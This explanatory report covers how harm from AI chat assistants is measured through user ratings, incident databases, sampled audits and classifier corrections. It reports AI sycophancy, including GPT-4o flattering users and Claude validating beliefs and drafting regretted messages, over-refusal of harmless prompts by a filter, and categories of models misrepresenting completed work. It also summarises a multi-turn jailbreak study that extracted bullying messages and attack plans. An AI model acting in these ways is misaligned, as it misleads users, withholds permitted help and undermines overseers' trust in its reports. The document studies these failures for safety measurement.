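Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used another Claude model to assess how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A conversation has moderate potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the assistant validates a questionable belief, and severe potential if it confirms a delusion. A conversation could distort values if the user lets the assistant decide what is right and wrong, and it could distort actions if the user hands over personal decisions or sends messages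 exactly as the assistant wrote them.

Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. A developer who used ratings to measure harm would have counted these conversations as better than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Ratings were again above the baseline where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below it where users had acted against their own values or made judgements that did not reflect them. This is probably because the researchers often identified the latter cases by users' expressions of regret, so those users had noticed the problem. A thumbs-down therefore seems to be a fair signal of harm that users recognise during the chat, but a poor or even inverted signal of harm they don't recognise. Because a rating covers a whole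 conversation, the data can't show whether users liked the distorting answer or would have preferred a more careful one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which probably made the model more agreeable. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

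Changes in ratings over time are also hard to interpret. In the Claude data, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a fault in a new model should appear all at once.

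Sharma and colleagues could not separate a real change from a change in who gives feedback or in how much users confide. Better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes, so fewer people rated conversations because of them. Suppose that 1,000 people each rate a conversation in a month, 600 of them because of a plain error, and that 20 of the other 400 conversations are distorting. If the developer halves the errors, only 700 people leave a rating, and the distorting share rises from 2% to 2.9% even though the number of distorting conversations is still 20. Users can also change the share by rating more or less often. A random sample of all conversations does not depend on who leaves a rating, and in such a sample the same researchers found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

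### What gets into an incident database

Public databases add another filter, because somebody usually has to publish the story first. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case through a web form, and editors review it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, supported by 4,743 reports, mostly from news and trade media. Most submitters had sent one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. Which incidents get recorded therefore depends on what journalists find interesting and how much time a few submitters have.

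An incident is also a poor unit for counting. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, some of whom edit the AI Incident Database, point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a language model with millions of users can repeat the same failure thousands of times even if it rarely makes things up. The database may hold one entry for all of these failures, or none. Its entry on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal covers many families whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Other harms are spread so thinly across a society that no individual victim could report them. The number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is also a poor measure of an incident's size because it mostly reflects press interest.

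News coverage also favours some kinds of harm. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the database and other public sources, looking for chatbot failures that had hurt the company running the chatbot. They kept only cases with credible evidence and a published transcript, which left 68. In almost 90% of these, the main damage was to the company's reputation. They acknowledge that this probably follows from using public failures, since a failure that nobody publicises has little effect on a company's reputation.

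### How much goes unreported in medicine

Research on drug safety suggests how many cases of harm a mature reporting system might miss. Doctors and regulators have run reporting schemes for decades, with standard forms and trained staff. The systematic review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions, for example by monitoring patients closely, and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% of these reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

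Even serious reactions often went unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

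The drug studies are a poor guide to how much harm from AI assistants goes unreported. The 94% figure would mean multiplying complaints by 17 (1 ÷ 0.06), but the middle half of the studies alone gives multipliers from about 6 to 50. Many of these studies also concern reactions that a doctor could recognise and report, whereas most people who use a chatbot at home have no professional watching. The reporting rate is probably lower than in medicine for serious harm outside the chat, though a thumbs-down button could make it higher for wrong answers that merely annoy someone.

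### What reports are good for

Detecting a problem takes far fewer reports than measuring it. At the lowest complaint rate in Raval's table, 0.35 per 1,000 victims, a fault that harmed 10,000 people would produce 3.5 complaints on average. If victims decide independently whether to complain, the chance of at least one complaint is about 97%. One complaint is easy to overlook among thousands, but someone who reads it can search for others, which costs little compared with a survey.

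Complainants can also describe a problem that nobody thought to look for, whereas auditors and survey designers must decide in advance what to count or ask about. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. Over the following weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. OpenAI says it learned that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems that its own tests miss.

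Someone who writes a complaint can include what happened after the chat ended, which may be the most important part. Costa and colleagues note that patients describe a drug reaction's effect on daily life in more detail than health professionals do, while professionals supply more of the clinical facts. A complaint may also name a person whom an investigator can call and whose medical or bank records might confirm the account. The FTC uses complaints as evidence when it takes companies to court, where even an accurate percentage from a random sample would be of little use.

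### Rising complaints and silence

Concluding that a product is worse because it receives more complaints requires a count of its users and evidence that the reporting rate has stayed the same. An assistant with ten times as many users should receive about ten times as many complaints if it is equally safe. Evidence of a steady reporting rate is hard to get after a news story, a lawsuit or a new report button. A large enough jump still deserves attention, since even the FTC's complete redesign raised complaints by only 28%. If complaints about one specific fault rise tenfold in the week after an update, and no publicity or change to the form explains the rise, there is good reason to suspect the update.

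The opposite claim, that a product with few complaints is safe, is even weaker. At 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims, a fault that harmed 1,000 people would have about a 70% chance of producing no complaints. Some of those people might have given the conversation a thumbs-up.

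## Auditing a random sample of conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied user ratings and also audited a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. False alarms can easily outnumber real cases in such an audit, because a problem may occur in only one conversation in a thousand.

### The steps of an audit

Auditors begin with a written definition of what they are counting. Sharma and colleagues wrote one for each kind of distortion, with levels from none to severe. They had a model summarise rated conversations, grouped the summaries to find recurring patterns, and then had Claude show a researcher examples until the boundaries between levels seemed clear. The definition of reality distortion potential excludes role-play that the user knows is role-play, but includes confident claims about another person's private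 thoughts or feelings, which the assistant can't know. A single answer can count as moderate if the stakes are high, as with a medical diagnosis.

An audit's result depends largely on its definition of harm. In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, Claude rarely invented facts. Most often it agreed too readily with something the user already believed, so an audit that counted only invented facts would have missed most of these cases. The result also depends on the severity cut-off. About 0.08% of conversations had severe reality distortion potential, but at least 7,200, or 0.48%, had moderate or severe potential.

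Next, the auditors draw a random sample from a list of conversations, and that list may be incomplete. Running the best available model on 1.5 million conversations would be expensive, so Anthropic's researchers first used a cheaper one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard irrelevant conversations such as purely technical work. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. It also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study doesn't count harm that these users may have done to other people.

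A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations for the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as strong attachment to the assistant or a crisis in the user's life. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, it checked for signs that the distortion had happened.

People then have to check the model's ratings. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the human in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The auditors need such a check before they can publish a rate and an interval that shows how far off it might be.

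### What the Claude audit found

| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |
| Observed distortion of beliefs | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045–0.052%) |
| Observed distortion of actions | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016–0.021%) |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
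| The same, about health and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, about software development | below 1% |

The 8% and the 0.076% come from the same sample but measure different things. The 8% includes moderate ratings and all three kinds of distortion, and covers only conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Software development makes up about 40% of Claude's use, which pulls the overall average down. The average would rise if more people asked Claude about their relationships, even if its answers stayed the same.

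Observed distortion, unlike potential, requires evidence from the user in the same conversation. For example, some users sent relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". The 0.048% of conversations with observed distortion are at most about one in ten of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% with severe potential does not give the share of severe cases that led to distorted beliefs, because the 0.048% also includes conversations with only moderate potential.

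The true share may well be higher, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers found no observed distortion of value judgements, but they don't conclude that none occurred. Some of the cases of observed distortion they did find may be false positives, because they had only a handful of real examples to test the part of the system that looks for it.

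Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This figure is an illustration, since they expect rates to differ between assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations, and sampling error alone would put the true rate between 0.072% and 0.080%. Mistakes by the two models could cause a much larger error. The researchers tested the screen by running both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screen discarded 12% of those in which Opus 4.5 found moderate or severe distortion potential or one of the four conditions. If it discarded severe reality distortion at the same rate in the random sample, the 0.076% should be about 0.086%. But the screen passed 22% of the rated conversations and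 only 7% of the random ones, so the two groups evidently differ, and the share it wrongly discarded could differ too.

False alarms are a bigger worry. Fifty conversations are too few to show how often Opus 4.5 rates a harmless conversation as severe. If it did so for 0.5% of the conversations that passed the screen, the false cases would amount to 0.037% of the whole sample, about half the published rate. Opus 4.5 also made some obvious mistakes, such as flagging users who made Claude call them master when it was supposed to flag users who treated Claude as their master. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture of behaviour rather than a precise measurement.

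### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that auditors read *n* conversations and find no cases. The true rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

An audit that finds no harm in 3,000 randomly sampled conversations rules out harm rates above about 0.1%, but it could easily miss a problem that affects one conversation in 10,000.

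When auditors do find cases, the precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many they find. To estimate a rate to within a fraction *r* of its true value, with 95% confidence, they need about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*r*² × *p*)

conversations. For a margin of 20%, *r* is 0.2, and the sample has to be large enough to contain about 96 cases:

| True rate | Conversations needed for a margin of 20% |
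|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |
| 0.076% | 126,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 |
| One in a million | 96 million |

Anthropic's sample was about twelve times larger than needed to estimate the rate of severe reality distortion potential with a 20% margin of error. The extra size helps when comparing topics, since each accounts for only part of the sample. But if a problem occurs in one in a million conversations, even a sample of 1.5 million would contain only one or two cases on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 100 such cases daily.

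The formula applies to independent conversations. If a few users supply many of the conversations and most of the cases, the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

### When most flags are false alarms

These sample sizes also assume that the auditors judge every conversation correctly, which no classifier does. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Most of the flags can be wrong even when both are high.

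If 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) have the problem, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 999,000 (0.5%). In total it flags 5,895 conversations, or 0.59%, which is nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of those flags are correct.

Auditors who know the classifier's error rates can work backwards. If *q* is the share of conversations flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

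*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *Se* × *p* represents the true cases that the classifier catches, and the rest are false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as judges. In the example, (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) gives 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

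The correction works only if the auditors know the specificity very precisely. If they believe it is 99.6% when it is really 99.5%, their estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If they believe it is 99.4%, they get a negative rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming it is 80% when it is really 90% raises the estimate only to 0.11%.

The auditors estimate these error rates by comparing the classifier's output with human labels for some conversations. To measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, they would need labels for about 19,000 conversations without the problem, and even an error of 0.1 points can double the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between conversations with and without the problem that makes the final interval shorter. For a problem this rare, nearly all the labelling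 should go to conversations without it.

The published interval should reflect uncertainty about the classifier as well as sampling error. In a study of peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then recalculated their result 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the sensitivity and specificity within their margins of error. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With three errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That much uncertainty may be tolerable when measuring something common, but it would make a rate of one in a thousand impossible to measure.

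The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in real traffic as in the labelled set. A new version of the assistant with a different style could change these rates, so auditors should check them again after a major update. Otherwise, they may mistake an increase in classifier errors for a rise in harm.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge in a commercial system that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. If the judge caught a random fifth of all failures, zero flags in 10,000 conversations would still limit the true rate to about 0.15%. But it may have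 been unable to detect whole types of failure, and in that case the absence of flags would put no limit on how common those types are.

### Stratified sampling

Auditors can have people read some of the conversations instead of assuming a specificity. Reading a simple random sample is inefficient because 999 in every 1,000 conversations in the example are harmless. Auditors can instead use stratified sampling, in which they divide the conversations into groups, or strata, read a larger share of the groups where they expect to find cases, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

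Suppose reviewers have time to read 11,000 of the million conversations. They read 1,000 of the 5,895 that the classifier flagged and find about 153 true cases. Each represents 5.9 cases in the flagged group, so that group contains about 900, give or take 130. Their other 10,000 come from the 994,105 unflagged conversations, which contain the 100 cases that the classifier missed. They can expect to find about one of these, which would represent about 99 cases in the unflagged group.

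Adding the two groups gives roughly 1,000 cases, or 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.15%. If the reviewers had read a simple random sample of 11,000 conversations, they would have found about 11 cases, and the interval would have been about 0.05% to 0.18%. If they had stratified the sample but forgotten the weights, they would have calculated a rate of 1.4% (154 cases in 11,000 conversations), which is fourteen times too high.

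Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where one more or one fewer case in the sample changes the estimated total by 99. Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by putting conversations that the classifier nearly flagged in a separate group and reading more of them, since missed cases are likely to be there. They can also group conversations by topic. If they calculate a rate for each topic and combine the rates in fixed proportions, the overall rate won't rise merely because more people have started discussing their relationships.

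PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the correction above, combines human and machine judgements without dividing by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. It starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it by the classifier's rate in the full sample minus its rate in the labelled sample. Suppose that people find a problem in 2% of labelled conversations, while the classifier flags 3% of those and 3.5% of the full sample. With full weight on the adjustment, the estimate is 2% + (3.5% − 3%) = 2.5%. PPI++ gives the adjustment less weight when the classifier is less informative. If a problem is very rare, though, a labelled random sample may contain no cases.

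### 20,000 conversations with a mental-health assistant

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team wanted to know how often a user mentioned suicide or self-harm without receiving crisis resources such as a helpline number. Ash has two safeguards against this. The chatbot itself can offer the resources, and a separate classifier displays a banner with them when it detects suicide risk in the user's messages.

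The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. An AI judge read each conversation four times, looking for any sign of suicide or self-harm risk. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the safety classifier had missed:

| | September | December |
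|---|---|---|
| Readings that had to raise a flag | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed, no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The three failures all concerned self-harm, not suicide. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't give a helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without offering resources, and the user later left a comment thanking it.

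Three failures in 20,000 conversations is 0.015%, with a 95% interval of about 0.003% to 0.044%. For suicide risk, where the researchers found no failures, the upper bound is 3 / 20,000, also 0.015%. Both calculations assume that the judge and the classifier missed no failures, but nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. Even if psychologists had read 1,000 of those and found no failures, the rest could still have contained nearly 60. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound.

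The change in threshold also makes the two months hard to compare. In September, when one flag in four readings was enough to trigger a review, psychologists found no risk in 84% of the conversations they reviewed, compared with 49% in December under the stricter rule. The stricter rule saved the psychologists time but probably missed more real cases, so the drop from three failures to none isn't good evidence that Ash improved.

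The researchers also report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations flagged by the judge. But psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800, and excluding them raises the rate to three in 536, or 0.56%. This is the most relevant of these figures for someone who tells Ash about self-harm. It is still low, but it measures only whether crisis resources appeared, not the quality of the rest of the answer.

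### Why test sets give much higher failure rates

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash through four published sets of test questions. On two of them, it failed about once in a thousand attempts or less. Its failure rates on the other two were much higher. On one, it directly answered 11.3% of suicide-related questions, a result the researchers compare with the failures in real use. On the other, it gave harmful answers to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 8.4% of those about eating disorders and 9.9% of those about drugs. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, the figure for suicide and self-harm rose to 10%.

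Much of the difference from 0.015% arises because every question in these sets touches on a risk, whereas the AI judge found possible suicide or self-harm content in only 4% of real conversations. The researchers also tested the chatbot without its separate safety classifier, so some failures in the tests might have triggered a banner in real use.

The tests and the audit also count different events. The audit counted a missing crisis resource as a failure, while the suicide test counted direct answers, including answers to harmless questions such as which state has the highest suicide rate. Ash gave direct answers to none of the high-risk questions and to 0.17% of the very-high-risk ones, so its average of 11.3% comes almost entirely from questions that clinicians considered less dangerous. Neither count measures how often Ash gives harmful advice to real users.

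Adversarial tests go further, because the tester tries to make the assistant fail. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. An AI attacker began each conversation with an innocent topic and had up to 20 turns to extract something harmful, such as bullying messages aimed at a child or plans for an attack. Another model scored the answers. Of 420 attacks, 145 (35%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, tested through its developer API, to 67% for Gemini's public website.

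Like the results of OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, the 35% is not a prevalence. Steel and colleagues say they simulated a determined user with some knowledge of how to overcome refusals. The rate also depends on their choice of ten harmful objectives, in two languages, on seven versions of the products, with three attempts at each. Without the two versions of Gemini, it would have been about 23%. To estimate a prevalence from the 35%, we would need to know how often real users make such attempts. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack like these and 35% succeeded, the prevalence would be 3.5 in a million.

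Such tests are useful because researchers don't have to wait for rare failures to occur. A random sample would need hundreds of thousands of conversations to catch one or two failures at that rate, while the McGill test cost about $42 in model access fees, plus computing time. The test also detected changes between versions. When Google replaced one Gemini model with another, successful attacks on the subject of self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, but those seeking bullying messages rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These samples are tiny, and repeated attempts at the same objective often gave different results. A product can also look very safe on this test because it refuses harmless questions. Only 5% of attacks on Meta AI succeeded, but its filter often blocked the harmless opening message.

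### What a transcript can show

Even a perfect reading of a transcript may not reveal harm. An affectionate reply might comfort one user and deepen another's isolation, and the difference may appear only after months of use. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, therefore propose that developers stop trying to infer psychological harm from conversations and count risk markers in the assistant's replies instead. The researchers, all at Microsoft, chose eight markers:

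- claiming to be conscious
- claiming to have had human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to feel emotions
- encouraging attachment, for example by asking the user to stay because the assistant would miss them
- presenting itself as better than human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- encouraging the user to invade someone's privacy

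The markers concern only what the assistant wrote, which the developer can change, so a detector needn't judge the user's state of mind. Akpinar and colleagues trained detectors on 47,062 replies that they had prompted three AI models to produce. In their best system, a simple classifier picked out likely cases and a language model then checked them. On replies that a person had labelled, its flags were right 86% of the time and it caught 76% of the true cases, averaged over the eight markers.

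Those figures can't be used to estimate how common the markers are. The researchers wrote their prompts to provoke the behaviour, so it is more common in their data than in ordinary use. The person who checked the labels also saw a sample with extra positive cases, because a random sample would have contained too few. In real traffic, where the markers are rarer, a larger share of the same detector's alarms would probably be false, as in the example of the classifier with 99.5% specificity.

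The team also tried the detectors on real conversations, but mostly checked only the flagged replies. For conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, they drew a stratified sample of 100 flags and weighted the results. About 76% of the two-stage system's flags were right, compared with 38% for the simple classifier alone. Checking only flags doesn't show how many cases the detector missed, which is needed to calculate the true rate.

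In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the share of replies flagged for at least one marker varied more than ninefold with the detection method. On the same 10,066 replies, it was 0.4% with the language model alone, 1.5% with the two-stage system, 3.2% with the simple classifier and 3.8% with a small neural network. The 1.5% is puzzling because the two-stage system flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so it should hardly ever flag more replies than the language model alone.

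Detectors like these may be more useful for finding patterns within conversations. In 705 conversations from a study of users with signs of delusion, a marker was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to appear in a reply if it had appeared in the previous one. A claim to have feelings that is repeated over many replies is a better reason to look closer than a single claim, which may be a slip. Akpinar and colleagues don't treat even repeated markers as proof of harm. To find out which patterns predict harm, researchers would have to follow users over time and measure their wellbeing separately from what the assistant said.

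## Which conversations and people the sample can reach

A random sample represents only the list that auditors draw it from. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame, and they call the whole group they want to describe the population. Sharma and colleagues took their 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, so their rates describe one company's consumer service during one week in December. The rates don't cover businesses that build Claude into their own products, or people who use other assistants. The crime surveys sample private households, so they miss prisoners and homeless people.

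When a frame omits part of the population, the published rate has a coverage error:

true rate − published rate = share missing × (rate among the missing − rate in the frame)

Sample size does not appear in this equation, so a larger sample does not reduce the coverage error. Sampling ten times as many conversations cuts the margin of sampling error by about two-thirds, but the more precise estimate can still be wrong. The coverage error is small if few conversations are missing, or if the missing ones are about as harmful as the rest. A developer can often work out how many are missing but seldom knows how harmful they are, because nobody has read them.

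### Gaps in a developer's logs

A developer's own logs are the largest sampling frame available, but published analyses usually cover only part of them. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT*, which uses messages from September 2026, covers only individual accounts. It omits business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI says it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

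*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic set a similar limit when it ran studies on its own data for three outside research groups. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each got results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic included only conversations from users on the Free, Pro and Max plans, excluding the Team and Enterprise plans and the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

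Developers can sample API traffic. Anthropic's 2025 Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, included a million API transcripts that represented roughly half of all such traffic, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. But the customer's software sits between Claude and the person affected, so the transcript may not show who that person is. Auditors must also sample the data before it is deleted, which may be within weeks if the customer's contract requires it, and they can't sample it at all if the contract forbids storage.

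The omission of business traffic may be one reason logs and surveys disagree about AI at work. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) describes a working paper in which Bick and colleagues compared workers' accounts of their AI use with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. Some correlations were as low as 0.10. The logs showed 0.0% of use for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers. The omission can't fully explain the disagreement. A manager who asks a chatbot to improve an email about next month's rota is managing, but a classifier given only the request may label it as writing.

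Analysts also remove some individual users. For its 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI excluded messages from logged-out users, deleted or banned accounts, people under 18, and users who had opted out of training. These exclusions may be reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they would leave relevant people out of a count of harm. Banned accounts may belong to people who used ChatGPT to hurt others, and some people may have deleted their accounts after a bad experience. People under 18 could be a large omission, since adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in the study (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

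Deleted and temporary chats can no longer be sampled once the developer erases its copy. They probably differ from the chats that remain, because people have more reason to delete a chat about something private than a request for a recipe. Auditors can avoid most of this loss by sampling each day's chats before the deletions take effect, if the developer's privacy terms allow it.

A company's rules determine whether a sample can include users who opt out of having their chats used to improve its models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review led by Jennifer King of Stanford, examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers. All six used customers' chats to improve their models, and some offered no way to opt out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*. A developer that offers an opt-out could still include users who choose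 it in a safety audit if its terms permit that. In METR's part of the Anthropic pilot, the sample of coding sessions included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Even a perfectly random sample of such sessions can't show anything for certain about people who refused.

No log audit covers open-weight models that people run privately. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending the developer anything. People who want to avoid a company's safety filters have a reason to do this, so the harm rate may well be higher in these conversations, but there is no central list of them to sample.

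Logs are also organised by account rather than by person. OpenAI acknowledges that its count of weekly users may be slightly too high because one person can have several accounts or devices. In SSRS's February 2026 survey, *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly*, many respondents reported using more than one AI platform. If someone in a crisis uses ChatGPT on Monday and Claude on Tuesday, each company sees only the conversations on its own platform, which may not be enough to recognise the problem.

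People who never use an assistant can still suffer harm from one. A child may receive bullying messages that a classmate generated, or a woman an accusation that her husband drafted with a chatbot. At most, such people appear in the logs as names in somebody else's conversation. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), so about half of adults can't appear in the logs as users. SSRS found that 52% of Americans had used one in the past week alone, so the two surveys must define use or sample people differently.

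### Why a sample of conversations contains so many heavy users

Even when drawn from a complete log, a random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users compared with a random sample of people. Someone who has 50 conversations a week is ten times as likely to supply any given conversation in the sample as someone who has five.

Suppose that in one week 90 people have five conversations each and another ten have 55 each. The heavy users are 10% of the people but have 55% of the conversations. The average person has ten conversations, but a randomly sampled conversation comes, on average, from someone who has 32.5. Now suppose that 0.1% of the light users' conversations are harmful and 1% of the heavy users' are. An auditor who samples conversations at random will find that about 0.6% are harmful, while one who picks people at random and reads one random conversation from each will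 find 0.19%.

The 0.6% figure is the right one for estimating the total number of harmful conversations, and the 0.19% figure is closer to a typical user's experience. If the heavy users are instead mostly programmers whose conversations rarely go wrong, sampling conversations will make the product look safer than it is for most people. An auditor who knows which conversations belong to the same user can calculate both figures from one sample. The first needs no weighting, and the second weights each conversation by one divided by that user's total number of conversations.

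Heavy use visibly affects the public datasets. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. One user wrote so often about characters from the video game Doki Doki Literature Club that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) removed every conversation that mentioned them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about 1.02 million English conversations from a later release of WildChat and had 248,000 left after filtering out frequently repeated queries. Data on how concentrated use is on ChatGPT itself are not public, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* could not determine how much of the text that ChatGPT processes comes from a small group of power users.

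Researchers commonly handle multiple conversations from the same person in one of two ways. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) kept at most one conversation per participant from PRISM, a public dataset of chats with people in several countries. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) kept 7,463 PRISM conversations from 1,389 participants but calculated the margins of error by repeatedly resampling participants instead of conversations. The second method gives a valid margin of error, but participants with more conversations still have more influence on the estimate.

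A sampling frame that links conversations to people lets researchers estimate both the share of conversations about a subject and the share of people who discuss it. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations. About 10% of the conversations were mainly about health, while 49% of the people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. Part of the gap comes from including secondary subjects, but much of it is probably due to many people asking about health occasionally.

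### OpenAI's test of a public substitute

Outsiders generally can't sample a company's logs. In June 2026 OpenAI published a test of whether the original WildChat, whose conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, could substitute for such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final answer to each one. A judge model graded the answers in 19 categories, including self-harm, emotional reliance and fabricated facts. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with OpenAI's estimates for the same models in real use by customers, which were based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

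For the three newest models, the WildChat rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. With an error of that size, a prediction of 0.03% could mean a true rate of 0.01% or 0.09%. 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. The true rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the method can usually distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but it can't reliably show whether an update has halved a problem. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.57.

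The method's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories tied to agentic work than in the other categories. In agentic work, a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. The six categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting what work the model has completed. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. The method is weak in these categories because most of the sampled conversations are short. About two-thirds have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

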